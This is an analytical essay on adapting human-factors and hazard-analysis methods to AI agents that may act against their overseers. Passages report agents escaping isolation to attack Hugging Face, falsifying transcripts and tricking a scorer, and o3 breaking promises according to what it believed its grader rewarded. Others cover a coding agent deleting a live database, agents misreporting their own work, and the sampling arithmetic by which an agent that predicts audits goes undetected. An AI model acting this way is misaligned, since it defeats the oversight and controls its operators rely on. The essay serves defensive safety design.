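# Human-factors analysis when the AI component may be adversarial

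## Human factors, hazard analysis and the control loop

Human factors is the study of how people perform with tools, machines and organisations, and engineers use its findings to design safer work. Typical questions are whether a nurse will notice a wrong dose on a crowded screen, and how long an operator can watch a steady dial before missing a change. Hazard analysis is a related method in safety engineering, in which analysts examine a design, ideally before anyone builds it, for ways it could cause harm. Both were developed to deal with machines that break and people who make mistakes. Companies now give some of their work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan a task and carry it out step by step with software tools. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how these methods are affected if an agent works against the people who oversee it. To answer that,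 one needs to know how the methods work without an adversary.

### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on process plants and aircraft cockpits, still frames much of the thinking about people who supervise machines. Engineers tended to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automated every task they could and left the operator the rest. The remaining tasks were watching the automation and taking over when it went wrong. Function allocation, the deliberate division of tasks between people and machines, aims to improve on this approach.

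People are bad at both monitoring an automated process and taking it over, for reasons that automation itself creates. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only been watching takes over as something of a beginner, when the process is already misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over suddenly from monitoring has no such feel. As for monitoring, Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened on the display. Having operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

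When a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, a person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Later research distinguished two ways in which people fail to monitor machines properly. Complacency means checking a machine less closely than one should, typically because other work competes for attention. Automation bias means giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. It produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented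 automation bias, which is a problem for any plan to oversee AI that relies on training alone.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* estimates the size of the effect with an experiment on software that warns prescribers of mistakes. Correct advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. These figures suggest that the software prevents more errors than it causes if it is wrong less than about 40% of the time (0.588 ÷ (0.588 + 0.866) ≈ 0.40). This estimate is rough because it treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that people would keep trusting an aid that was wrong so often. Still, it explains why people keep using aids that are known to mislead them.

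Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems return in a stronger form with AI agents. An agent repeatedly stops to ask its user for permission, and users develop "approval fatigue" and no longer pay close attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The evidence that long use of agents erodes the skills an overseer needs is weaker, and rests partly on early studies and self-reports.

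*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control, even though few of its own solutions would work without people who adapt. Such variation includes an overseer departing from the checklist because something looks odd.

### The control loop

A person adjusting an unfamiliar shower is a controller. Turning the tap is a control action, the flow of water is the controlled process, and the warmth on the skin is the feedback. The person uses the feedback to form a belief, such as that the water is still too cold, before turning the tap again. In their handbook for hazard analysts, Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the term "process model" for what a controller, human or machine, believes about the thing it controls. The controller also has a rule for choosing an action based on its beliefs, which here is "if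 the water is too cold, add more hot".

Now suppose that hot water takes ten seconds to come up the pipe. The person turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, and ten seconds later jumps out because the water is too hot. The tap, the boiler and the person's skin all worked. The person turned the tap too far because the late feedback left them with an outdated belief about the water temperature.

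In Leveson and Thomas's account of the Mars Polar Lander crash, the software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Engineers expected the leg sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on loops like these. It treats safety as a control problem, and analysts use it to look for ways control of a system can become inadequate, whether or not any component fails.

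Older methods look mainly for broken parts. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it, joined by AND and OR. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the components one at a time and lists how each could fail and what would follow. Both suit pumps and valves with known failure rates. They are much less useful for the lander, or for the calendar agent described in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). That agent finds a clash between a work meeting and its user's clinic appointment, moves the meeting, and reveals what the appointment is for when it notifies the colleagues. There is no attacker, and the calendar and the email both work. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and many more. Leveson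 devised the accident model on which STPA rests, and the handbook supports this claim only by citing workshop presentations, so "every" deserves some caution. The narrower claim, that a search for broken parts will miss accidents in which no part breaks, is true almost by definition.

### The four steps of STPA, on an agent that changes software

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company that they modelled from public documents. A smaller version of their case is enough to show the method. It has an engineer, a safety team, and an agent that can edit the company's code and run commands on its computers. Suppose the agent is honest. It tries to do what the engineer asks, but sometimes gets it wrong.

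The first step is to name the losses, meaning outcomes that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. Carlucci and colleagues list six, among them the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. A firm that keeps customers' records would add the loss of those records. Then come the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. For a nuclear plant, Leveson and Thomas count a release of radioactive material as a hazard but not the direction of the wind, because engineers can do something about the release. They also keep broken parts off the list. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who writes it down this early will tend to overlook the other causes. Three of the eight hazards in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis matter most for the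 small case:

- The agent has permissions that exceed what its task requires.
- The agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in.
- The company has come to depend on the agent's setup in ways that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown.

Each hazard yields a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet so that the hazard does not arise. The analyst writes the first draft by simply inverting the hazard, so "the agent has permissions that exceed what its task requires" becomes "the agent's permissions must not exceed what its task requires". Carlucci and colleagues then add two fallbacks. If the agent does hold excess permissions, the system must detect the mismatch and revoke them before the agent can use them. If the agent has already used them and done damage, the system must find the unauthorised actions and undo them, including removing any accounts the agent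 created. These constraints leave the method open, as Leveson and Thomas advise at this stage, because an analyst who has already settled on, say, a confirmation box may never consider anything better.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback comes back. The safety team is at the top and can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer is next, and instructs the agent through a chat window, sets its permissions and can also stop it. The agent is below the engineer and writes code and runs commands, and the codebase is at the bottom. Commands go down the map and feedback comes up. Error messages and test results reach the agent, the agent reports to the engineer, and a monitoring system passes records of the agent's activity to the safety team. The agent is controlled by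 the engineer and also controls the code. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems in general can have both roles. Because the agent is a controller, it has a process model of its own, which can be wrong. An arrow on the map shows only that a channel exists, and Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that commands sent through it will be obeyed.

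In the third step, the analyst identifies the contexts in which each command would lead to a hazard. Whether a command is hazardous depends mostly on context, since deleting a database can be routine in one setting and disastrous in another. Leveson and Thomas sort these unsafe control actions into four types and maintain that there are provably no others. The first three rows of the table follow Carlucci and colleagues. Because they list nothing under wrong duration, which applies only to actions that last for a while, the examples in the fourth row are illustrations not drawn from their work.

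| Type | Engineer or safety team | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | Does not stop the agent while it is producing harmful output | Does not run a command that the task needs |
| Given | Stops the agent while it is working normally | Runs a command that goes beyond its task |
| Mistimed | Stops the agent after the harmful output is already out | Writes code before it has the full specification, or after the engineer has cancelled the task |
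| Wrong duration | Leaves write access open after the task has ended | Breaks off a transfer of data halfway |

Stopping a healthy agent belongs in the table because it can do harm. Carlucci and colleagues describe a causal pattern in which a false alarm erodes trust between controllers, so that the next justified order to stop is less likely to be given, or to be effective if it is.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action or a hazard comes about. Take the action "the agent deletes a storage volume while the volume holds customers' live data". The wording gives the true state of the volume and leaves out what the agent believed, because a false belief is a cause and belongs in the scenario. An honest agent could do this by mistake. Suppose the engineer has asked it to repair something in the test environment, a copy of the system for trying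 things out. The agent believes that the volume is part of that copy, because its feedback doesn't show which environment a volume serves. Its access token, which someone issued for another job, also works on the live system. The agent asks for approval, and the engineer, who has approved dozens of requests that day, clicks without reading. The storage service immediately deletes the volume and the backups stored on it. The monitoring system flags the session, but a human reviewer does not open it until half an hour later.

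Much of this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, described in a post quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* how a coding agent on a routine task in the test environment deleted the live database and all its volume-level backups with a single call to the firm's infrastructure provider. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports the broad token, the missing confirmation and the backups on the same volume, and Crane put more weight on these than on the model's decision. The scenario's mistaken belief and tired engineer are suppositions.

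A list of factors ("broad token, no confirmation, tired engineer") would have left out how they combined to cause the harm. Leveson and Thomas call such lists the most common mistake in this step and say they amount to falling back on FMEA. The full chain also shows which repairs are worth making. The deletion took nine seconds, and in the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, a human looks at a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, so a somewhat faster reviewer would not have prevented it. A storage service that holds every deletion for a day would have saved the data, as would a token that works only in the test environment. Doshi and colleagues propose that something outside the agent check each call before it runs, because a model may misread even a clearly written rule.

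How much an analysis like this finds depends on who does it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labour-intensive and identifies that labour, rather than the method's value, as the main obstacle to its use. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help draft about 250 loss scenarios for their simple control structure, found them too detailed to work with, and condensed them into 35 general patterns, including automation bias. The scenarios may be incomplete even if the four types of unsafe control action cover every case. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

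## The assumption that every component is trying to help

The agent in the deletion scenario was honest. It was trying to repair the test environment but was mistaken about where a storage volume belonged. Most human-factors work assumes that every person and component in a system acts in good faith, and several authors state this openly.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) draws on how people work together to argue that joint activity depends on a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. The parties must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and must maintain shared knowledge and assumptions. Their goals need not be identical. Drivers on a highway, for example, follow the rules of the road because each wants a safe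 journey. But anyone who intends to leave the Compact has to signal it. A driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that the car will be less predictable.

An agent working against its team would have good reason not to signal it. Under the Compact, Klein and colleagues ask an agent to accept the joint goals, make its intentions obvious, and tell the others when it is unable or unwilling to take part fully. They wrote in 2004 that no automation existing or on the horizon could enter fully into the Compact, but they were thinking of a lack of competence. They compared possible future agents to a young child or a novice, who takes language too literally and anticipates badly. None of their ten challenges covers an agent that understands the Compact well and breaks it on purpose.

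*Trusting AI Teammates* (National Academies, 2022) observes that most research on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal. It suggests that this assumption deserves examination, and gives the example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It mostly discusses goals that diverge for ordinary reasons, such as an AI acting on wider information than its human partner has, and how the two can adapt and negotiate their goals. Such negotiation works only if both sides are reasonably honest about what they want.

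The clearest and oldest statement of this assumption is in a handbook that Sandia National Laboratories drafted for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1980. The handbook estimates the probabilities of human error for tasks in nuclear power plants. It covers people who intend to do the correct thing and sometimes fail, and the last limitation listed in its introduction is that it "does not deal with malevolent behavior".

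The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variation in work can combine into an accident, has a similar premise. According to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, working conditions never completely match those prescribed, so people and organisations adjust, but only approximately, because time and information are limited. These adjustments explain both why things go right and why they go wrong. Carlucci and colleagues, who applied FRAM to a coding agent, point out that the method assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption.

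*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) carries the assumption over to AI. It takes the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve common causes of human error, and finds a counterpart for each in AI agents. The counterpart of fatigue, for example, is a task with more context than the agent can process. The paper mentions sabotage as one source of intentional error, but none of its twelve counterparts is deliberate. In one example, an agent completes only the first and last steps of a five-step task and reports that it completed all five. The paper compares this to a person who feels pressure to report success. That may be the right explanation, but an agent that was hiding the three missing steps would produce the same report. Relieving the pressure would not stop such an agent, and detecting what it hid calls for a record of the steps that the agent does not write itself.

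### The argument, premise by premise

The case against using these methods unchanged on an AI that may be adversarial goes like this:

1. Methods based on error treat failures as independent of the controls.
2. The behaviour of a strategic component, meaning one that pursues an aim of its own, depends on the controls placed on it.
3. So the failure rate that people measure while they are watching a strategic component sets no upper limit on what it does when they are not.

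As worded, the first premise is too strong. Guidance on human failure from Britain's Health and Safety Executive attributes the likelihood of failure to factors such as workload, time pressure, distraction and interface design. Controls can change all of these. A second signature takes time, for example, and a worker who knows that a colleague will check the result may check it less carefully. Error-based methods require only the narrower assumption that, under fixed working conditions, a slip is no more likely on an unchecked action than on a checked one. A tired technician, for instance, does not misread only the gauges that nobody else will read. This assumption seems about right for slips, and it lets an analyst apply an error rate from a sample to the rest of the work.

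STPA assigns no probabilities, so the premise does not apply to it directly. But an analyst who considers only honest mistakes will still leave deliberate harm out of the loss scenarios.

The second premise is true by definition, and the dispute is over whether a particular AI is a strategic component. The argument matters even to a designer who doesn't believe that it is, as long as the available tests cannot rule it out. However, a component can respond only to controls it has some information about, a condition the argument leaves unstated. An agent that knows auditors check one action in twenty, but not which one, can respond to the overall rate, perhaps by doing harm less often. If it also knows which action they will check, it can behave well on that one and do as it likes on the other nineteen.

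When auditors choose actions at random and the agent cannot predict their choice, the audited actions are a fair sample even of a strategic agent's work. But the sample only describes the agent under that level of auditing, and people often want to use it to predict behaviour under a different one. Suppose a company finds no problems in six months of audits and then cuts its auditing by four fifths. Other things being equal, a faulty agent would go on failing at about the same rate as before. The six months are much weaker evidence of what a strategic agent will do next, because its behaviour depended on the amount of auditing, which the company has just changed.

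### An audit of 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and auditors check a random 5% of them. Suppose also, optimistically, that the auditors recognise every harmful action they check.

If 100 of the actions are harmful and scattered at random, the audit has a 95% chance of missing each one. The chance of missing all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the auditors have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. On average they catch only five. With an ordinary fault, catching a few is often enough, because one example can lead engineers to the cause, and repairing it prevents the rest.

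If the agent does harm only once, the chance of catching it is 5%, the same as for an honest agent that makes a single mistake. But the honest agent's mistake could happen anywhere, and most places are not very important. A strategic agent could save its one harmful action for the occasion when it would achieve the most.

If the agent can tell which actions the auditors will check, and does harm only in the others, the chance of catching it is zero however much harm it does. The auditors see 500 clean actions, as they would from a harmless agent. The chance of catching an agent that can only guess would be somewhere in between. In the second and third rows below, the agent picks actions that are less likely than average to be audited.

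| Harmful actions | Chance that auditors check each one | Chance of catching at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100, at random | 5% | 99.4% |
| 100, where the agent guesses that audits are rare | 1% | 63% |
| 100, where the agent guesses better | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Any number, only where there is no audit | 0% | 0% |

More auditing is an inefficient way to catch rare harm. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 randomly distributed harmful actions, auditors need to check about 3% of all actions. If there is only one harmful action, they need to check 95%. A clean result also doesn't rule out dozens of harmful actions, even when the agent cannot predict the sample. If 58 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them appeared in the 500 checked.

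Auditors can draw their sample after the work is finished, so that the agent can't predict which actions they will check. This brings the chance of catching a single harmful action back up to only 5%. To prevent irreversible harm, a company needs a control that applies to every action of the dangerous type before it takes effect.

Risk analysts ran into the same problem with terrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008), a National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment and found, among other shortcomings, that it failed to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

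This sort of mistake can put protection in the wrong place. *Nature plays with dice* models mathematically how to divide a limited defence budget among several sites, both when the threat is chance and when it is an adversary. The best policy against chance concentrates the money where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

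A made-up case shows why. A company has six hours to secure two systems, and a failure in either would cause 100 units of damage. Each hour of work reduces that damage by 10 for system A and by 5 for system B. If one failure is coming and is equally likely to hit either system, the company should spend all six hours on A, which brings the average damage down to 70. But an adversary would then choose B and cause the full 100. Spending two hours on A and four on B would limit the damage to 80 whichever system fails. That is 10 more than the average for a random failure, but 20 less than an adversary could cause if all the time went to A.

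### Rule-breakers and saboteurs

A defender of human factors could fairly say that the argument so far has ignored the field's work on people who break rules on purpose. The HSE guidance separates errors, which are unintended, from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason, a psychologist who studies human error, describes people weighing the benefits of a violation, such as saving time or meeting a deadline, against the possible costs, including accidents, punishment and the disapproval of friends. Shortcuts become routine where people are rarely punished for them or rewarded for compliance, so this behaviour plainly depends on the controls.

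Reason's examples also show how these people differ from an adversary. British Rail prohibited shunters, the workers who couple wagons, from standing between the wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some couplings were so short that they could be connected only at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed. Shunters therefore had to stay between the wagons, and every year some died there. They broke the rule to couple the wagons, which their employer also wanted. Reason therefore favors raising the benefits of compliance, through workable and quick procedures, over stiffening penalties. This is good advice for a workforce that shares the employer's goal, but it would do little about someone who wanted the wagons to crash.

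The literature mentions people who intend harm but mostly does not analyze them. HSE describes violations as usually well-meaning and rarely malicious. Reason writes that violators, other than terrorists and saboteurs, do not intend the bad outcomes. SKYbrary's *Violation* (2024), an article in an aviation safety reference, counts sabotage as a violation in theory but sets it aside as "another subject". *An Empirically Derived Taxonomy of Pilot Violation Behavior* (2012) goes further and sorts violations by intention into four classes, one of which is "malevolent". Aviation experts who applied the classes to six accident reports agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. So people can label malice consistently after an accident, but the test did not address whether anyone could have detected or prevented it beforehand.

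The defence answers the claim that human factors research does not cover behaviour that responds to controls, but it does not justify the error rates, which exclude deliberate harm. Setting sabotage aside may also have been more reasonable for people than it is for AI. A malicious employee is usually one person among many, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and if one copy has a hidden aim, the others probably do too.

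### What does not depend on the assumption

Even if the AI is not trying to help, the engineer and the reviewer usually are, and human-factors findings about them still apply. Too many requests will wear out a reviewer whether or not the agent is honest, and automation bias affects people whether the work they check is good or bad. Klein and colleagues note that alarms with rigid thresholds tend to go off too early and too often, or else too late, which is a problem for the person at the screen whatever triggered the alarm. A display that shows which environment a storage volume serves would help an engineer spot a dangerous request from an honest or adversarial agent, provided the information comes from the storage service and not from the agent.

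Likewise, if a delay causes an order to stop to arrive after a deletion, the order is too late whatever the reason for the deletion. Carlucci and colleagues stress that none of the patterns they found with FRAM requires strategic intent.

Klein and colleagues also describe policy, a tool that does not rely on the Basic Compact. It lets people set limits on an agent's behaviour, and change them while the agent runs, without the agent's cooperation. For example, an access token that works only in the test environment would keep an agent out of the live database whether the agent had confused the two environments or knew which one it was trying to reach.

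## Faulty, compromised and strategic components

Most controls, unlike the restricted token, work better against some kinds of bad behaviour than others, so a designer needs to know which kind to expect.

A faulty component fails by accident, because of wear, a bug or a misread instruction. A compromised component is one that an outside attacker has turned against its owner. A strategic component responds to controls in pursuit of its own aim.

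Security engineers have long separated accidents from attacks. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrast a computer governed by Murphy's law with one whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that an adversary causes such failures repeatedly. *Schneider on Security* attributes component failures to natural events such as earthquakes and thunderstorms, and operator errors to training, competence and the user interface. Unlike an attacker, these causes do not search for a system's weak points.

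A compromised component can serve an attacker's aim without having one of its own. Anderson and Needham describe a satellite TV company that controlled access through its customers' decoders. When a customer stopped paying, the company sent the decoder a message that disabled the viewing card. Attackers adapted to this control by replacing a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the message.

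A strategic component can respond to a control in three ways. It can game the control by meeting its letter while defeating its purpose, evade it by acting where the control does not reach, or deceive the overseer or an automated check about what happened. In control-loop terms, deception corrupts the controller's process model.

Suppose a company adds a rule that an agent's code must pass a set of tests before it goes live.

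| Component | What happens once the rule is in place |
| --- | --- |
| Faulty | The agent makes the same mistakes as before, and the tests catch some of them |
| Compromised | The attacker learns of the tests and looks for an instruction that gets harmful code through |
| Strategic, gaming | The agent writes code that passes the tests but does not do the job |
| Strategic, evading | The agent makes its change by a route that the tests do not cover |
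| Strategic, deceiving | The agent reports that the tests passed when they did not |

Any of the results in the last three rows could also be an accident, as with the agent that skipped three of its five steps. To tell the difference, the company has to change the control and see what happens. If the company makes the test results easier to read, a confused agent should misreport them less often, while an agent that was hiding failures would keep misreporting them or find another way to hide them.

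### Hard cases

A chatbot that praises bad business plans may be faulty, or it may be gaming its ratings. If training on users' ratings has left it with a fixed habit of praise, it is faulty and will praise a bad plan whoever judges the answer. It is gaming the rating if it praises the plan because it expects the user to rate the answer, but gives a frank verdict when it expects an accountant to rate it.

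*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) makes the same distinction. It calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that the model's beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour, where a grader is any process that scores or monitors the model's output. A model can collect high scores out of habit without having any such beliefs. The paper also treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, so the same chatbot could flatter users out of habit in conversation but seek reward by gaming the tests when it writes code.

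An agent is compromised if, for example, it reads a web page and obeys an instruction that a stranger planted there to send them its user's files. The useful repairs are to stop the agent from treating web text as instructions and to limit what it can send. Retraining its values would not address the problem. The defender should still expect the attack to change, because the stranger can rewrite the instruction. If the instruction came from another agent inside the company, the label "compromised" would no longer fit because there would be no outside attacker, but the same repairs would help.

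A model that behaves better when it detects a test is harder to classify as faulty, compromised or strategic. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from remarking that it might be in a test, and in some cases this made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The wider evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, and another in which such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

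A model that behaves more carefully when it appears to be under test may not be pursuing a goal. Training may simply have taught it to be careful when a prompt looks like an exam. Such a model would not search for a way around a new control, so it counts as faulty rather than strategic. But its test scores are no better a guide to ordinary use than a strategic model's, and designers should treat them with the same caution. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

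### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues came close to testing the definition of a strategic component directly. They changed what a model believed about a control and measured how its behaviour changed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever an automated grader scores highly. None had received safety training.

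The researchers trained the grader's preference into the model because a capable model that saw it in the prompt might recognise a test and answer accordingly. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts, and trained two copies of each model version on opposite stories. In one story, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other story reversed these preferences. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

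Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column, where the leadership wanted the task finished. The late version broke it less often there. Its rate before reading any documents was already close to 87%, so the striking result is the fall to 9%. The late version could keep its promises, and mostly did when it believed the grader was rewarding honesty.

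The same pattern appeared in a second honesty test, about falsifying reports, and in harmless coding-style choices such as single or double quotation marks. On style, the grader's influence grew over training, while results for conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little. This difference counts against the explanation that later versions had simply learned the documents better.

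The results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to get their documents to work reliably. The models had no safety training and were not the ones OpenAI released. The study still shows that a commercial training run can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it predicts its grader will reward.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

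In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve that way because of an oversight. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

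METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified the main motive of about 60% as understanding the program that would score them, and that of roughly 30% as finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible, so they were looking for a way to make a cheat pass as a legitimate solution.

In pursuit of a test score, the agents got around the isolation and worked on tricking the scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain entries that the agents had falsified, and all those that METR found were small trials. The agents were preparing for the scorer to check their transcripts, as they believed it would, but OpenAI had never implemented that check. A component's strategic behaviour depends on the controls it believes are in place, which may differ from the ones that exist.

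METR found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but that this rarely stopped them. However, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

METR's classification of the attackers' motives calls for caution, because METR relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, often found those agents unreliable, and had no time to check the classification carefully. Some attackers may also have been more like the agent that obeys a planted line. METR notes that attackers received requests from other agents and may have taken them as instructions, and a quarter of the 100 had apparently joined at least partly because another agent assigned them work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*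 describes the model behind about 95% of the agents involved as an internal research prototype not intended for release. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Twenty thousand ordinary sessions

Failures in everyday use appear much less severe. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on real projects. They used a language model to find episodes where the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and kept 16,118 that the conversation supported. In 90.50% of these, the only consequences were extra effort for the developer and reduced trust in the agent. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and eleven episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse.

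Most of the causes that Tang and colleagues could identify are familiar from human-factors work. Agents failed to follow a clear instruction, filled in a vague one wrongly, or acted before looking at enough of the project. These causes, and the fall in episodes per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, can be explained without assuming that the agents had aims of their own.

The study could not have found a successful deception, though, because it counts only the problems that developers noticed and mentioned. In 22.58% of episodes the agent misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early, and for nearly half of these the logs showed no cause. They may all be honest mistakes. False reports and violations of developers' explicit constraints became a larger share of the problems over time. The count of eleven is also rough, because the language model's severity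 ratings matched human experts' ratings only 64% of the time.

Tang and colleagues warn against reading their figures as evidence that the agents are inherently safe. Only 9.33% of episodes reached a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The low rate of lasting damage is therefore partly due to developers intervening, and it may be higher for agents that work unsupervised for hours.

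Neither these logs nor the break-in shows how often agents behave strategically. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that some current models can do so under some conditions, that most recorded problems have more ordinary explanations, and that a developer often cannot tell whether strategic behavior caused a given problem.

### A design assumption is not an accusation

An AI is untrusted when the system's design does not assume it will behave well, whatever its true aims. Similarly, a bank that requires two signatures on large payments does not rely on its cashiers' honesty to keep the money safe, but it isn't accusing them of theft. A claim that an agent is deceiving us needs evidence about the agent, whereas a requirement that the system stay safe even if the agent deceives us should be judged by what it protects and what burdens it adds.

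Suppose that holding every deletion for a day costs a company $1,000 a year, and that losing its customers' records would cost $1 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that it would prevent such a loss is above 0.1% a year. That chance includes deletions by an agent that is confused, hijacked by an attacker or pursuing a hidden aim. The company does not need to know how the risk divides among these causes, and after the PocketOS deletion it could reasonably put the risk from confusion alone above 0.1%.

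The division matters more when a control works against accidents but not against an adversary. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach, which sorts risks partly by who, if anyone, is the adversary. Where there is no adversary, they expect standard practices such as testing to reduce the risk drastically. Where the AI itself may be the adversary, they want developers first to try to train a model with the right aims, and then to add monitoring and access control as a second line of defence, to limit the harm if the training has failed. They design this second line as if the AI were an "untrusted insider", without claiming that it is one.

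A hazard analysis can include the same assumption as a loss scenario. Barrett and colleagues include one in which an AI has goals its designers did not intend and obeys commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. An analyst can ask whether the stop command would still work in that scenario without believing that the company's agent is like this.

The assumption of deceit should not carry over into accident investigations. The right repair depends on the cause, and investigators who presumed deceit could easily overlook a misleading display.

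### Objections

A component can meet the definition of strategic without having human motives, despite the complaint that this kind of analysis reads such motives into software. Højmark and colleagues measured whether o3's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader, and their result holds whether or not o3 wanted anything as a person does. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as the AI "knowingly" causing harm against its developer's intent, but use "knowingly" so broadly that it covers an "instinctive" bias picked up in training. METR also puts "motives" in quotation marks when it calls for inquiries into how they arise from training and deployment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

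The complaint does apply to picturing the AI as a human spy, which is a different mistake. A designer who planned only for a spy, who would hide from people and protect itself, would have missed much of what the agents did in the Hugging Face attack. The agents focused mostly on an automated scorer and did little to disguise their written reasoning, where they discussed their cheating openly. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

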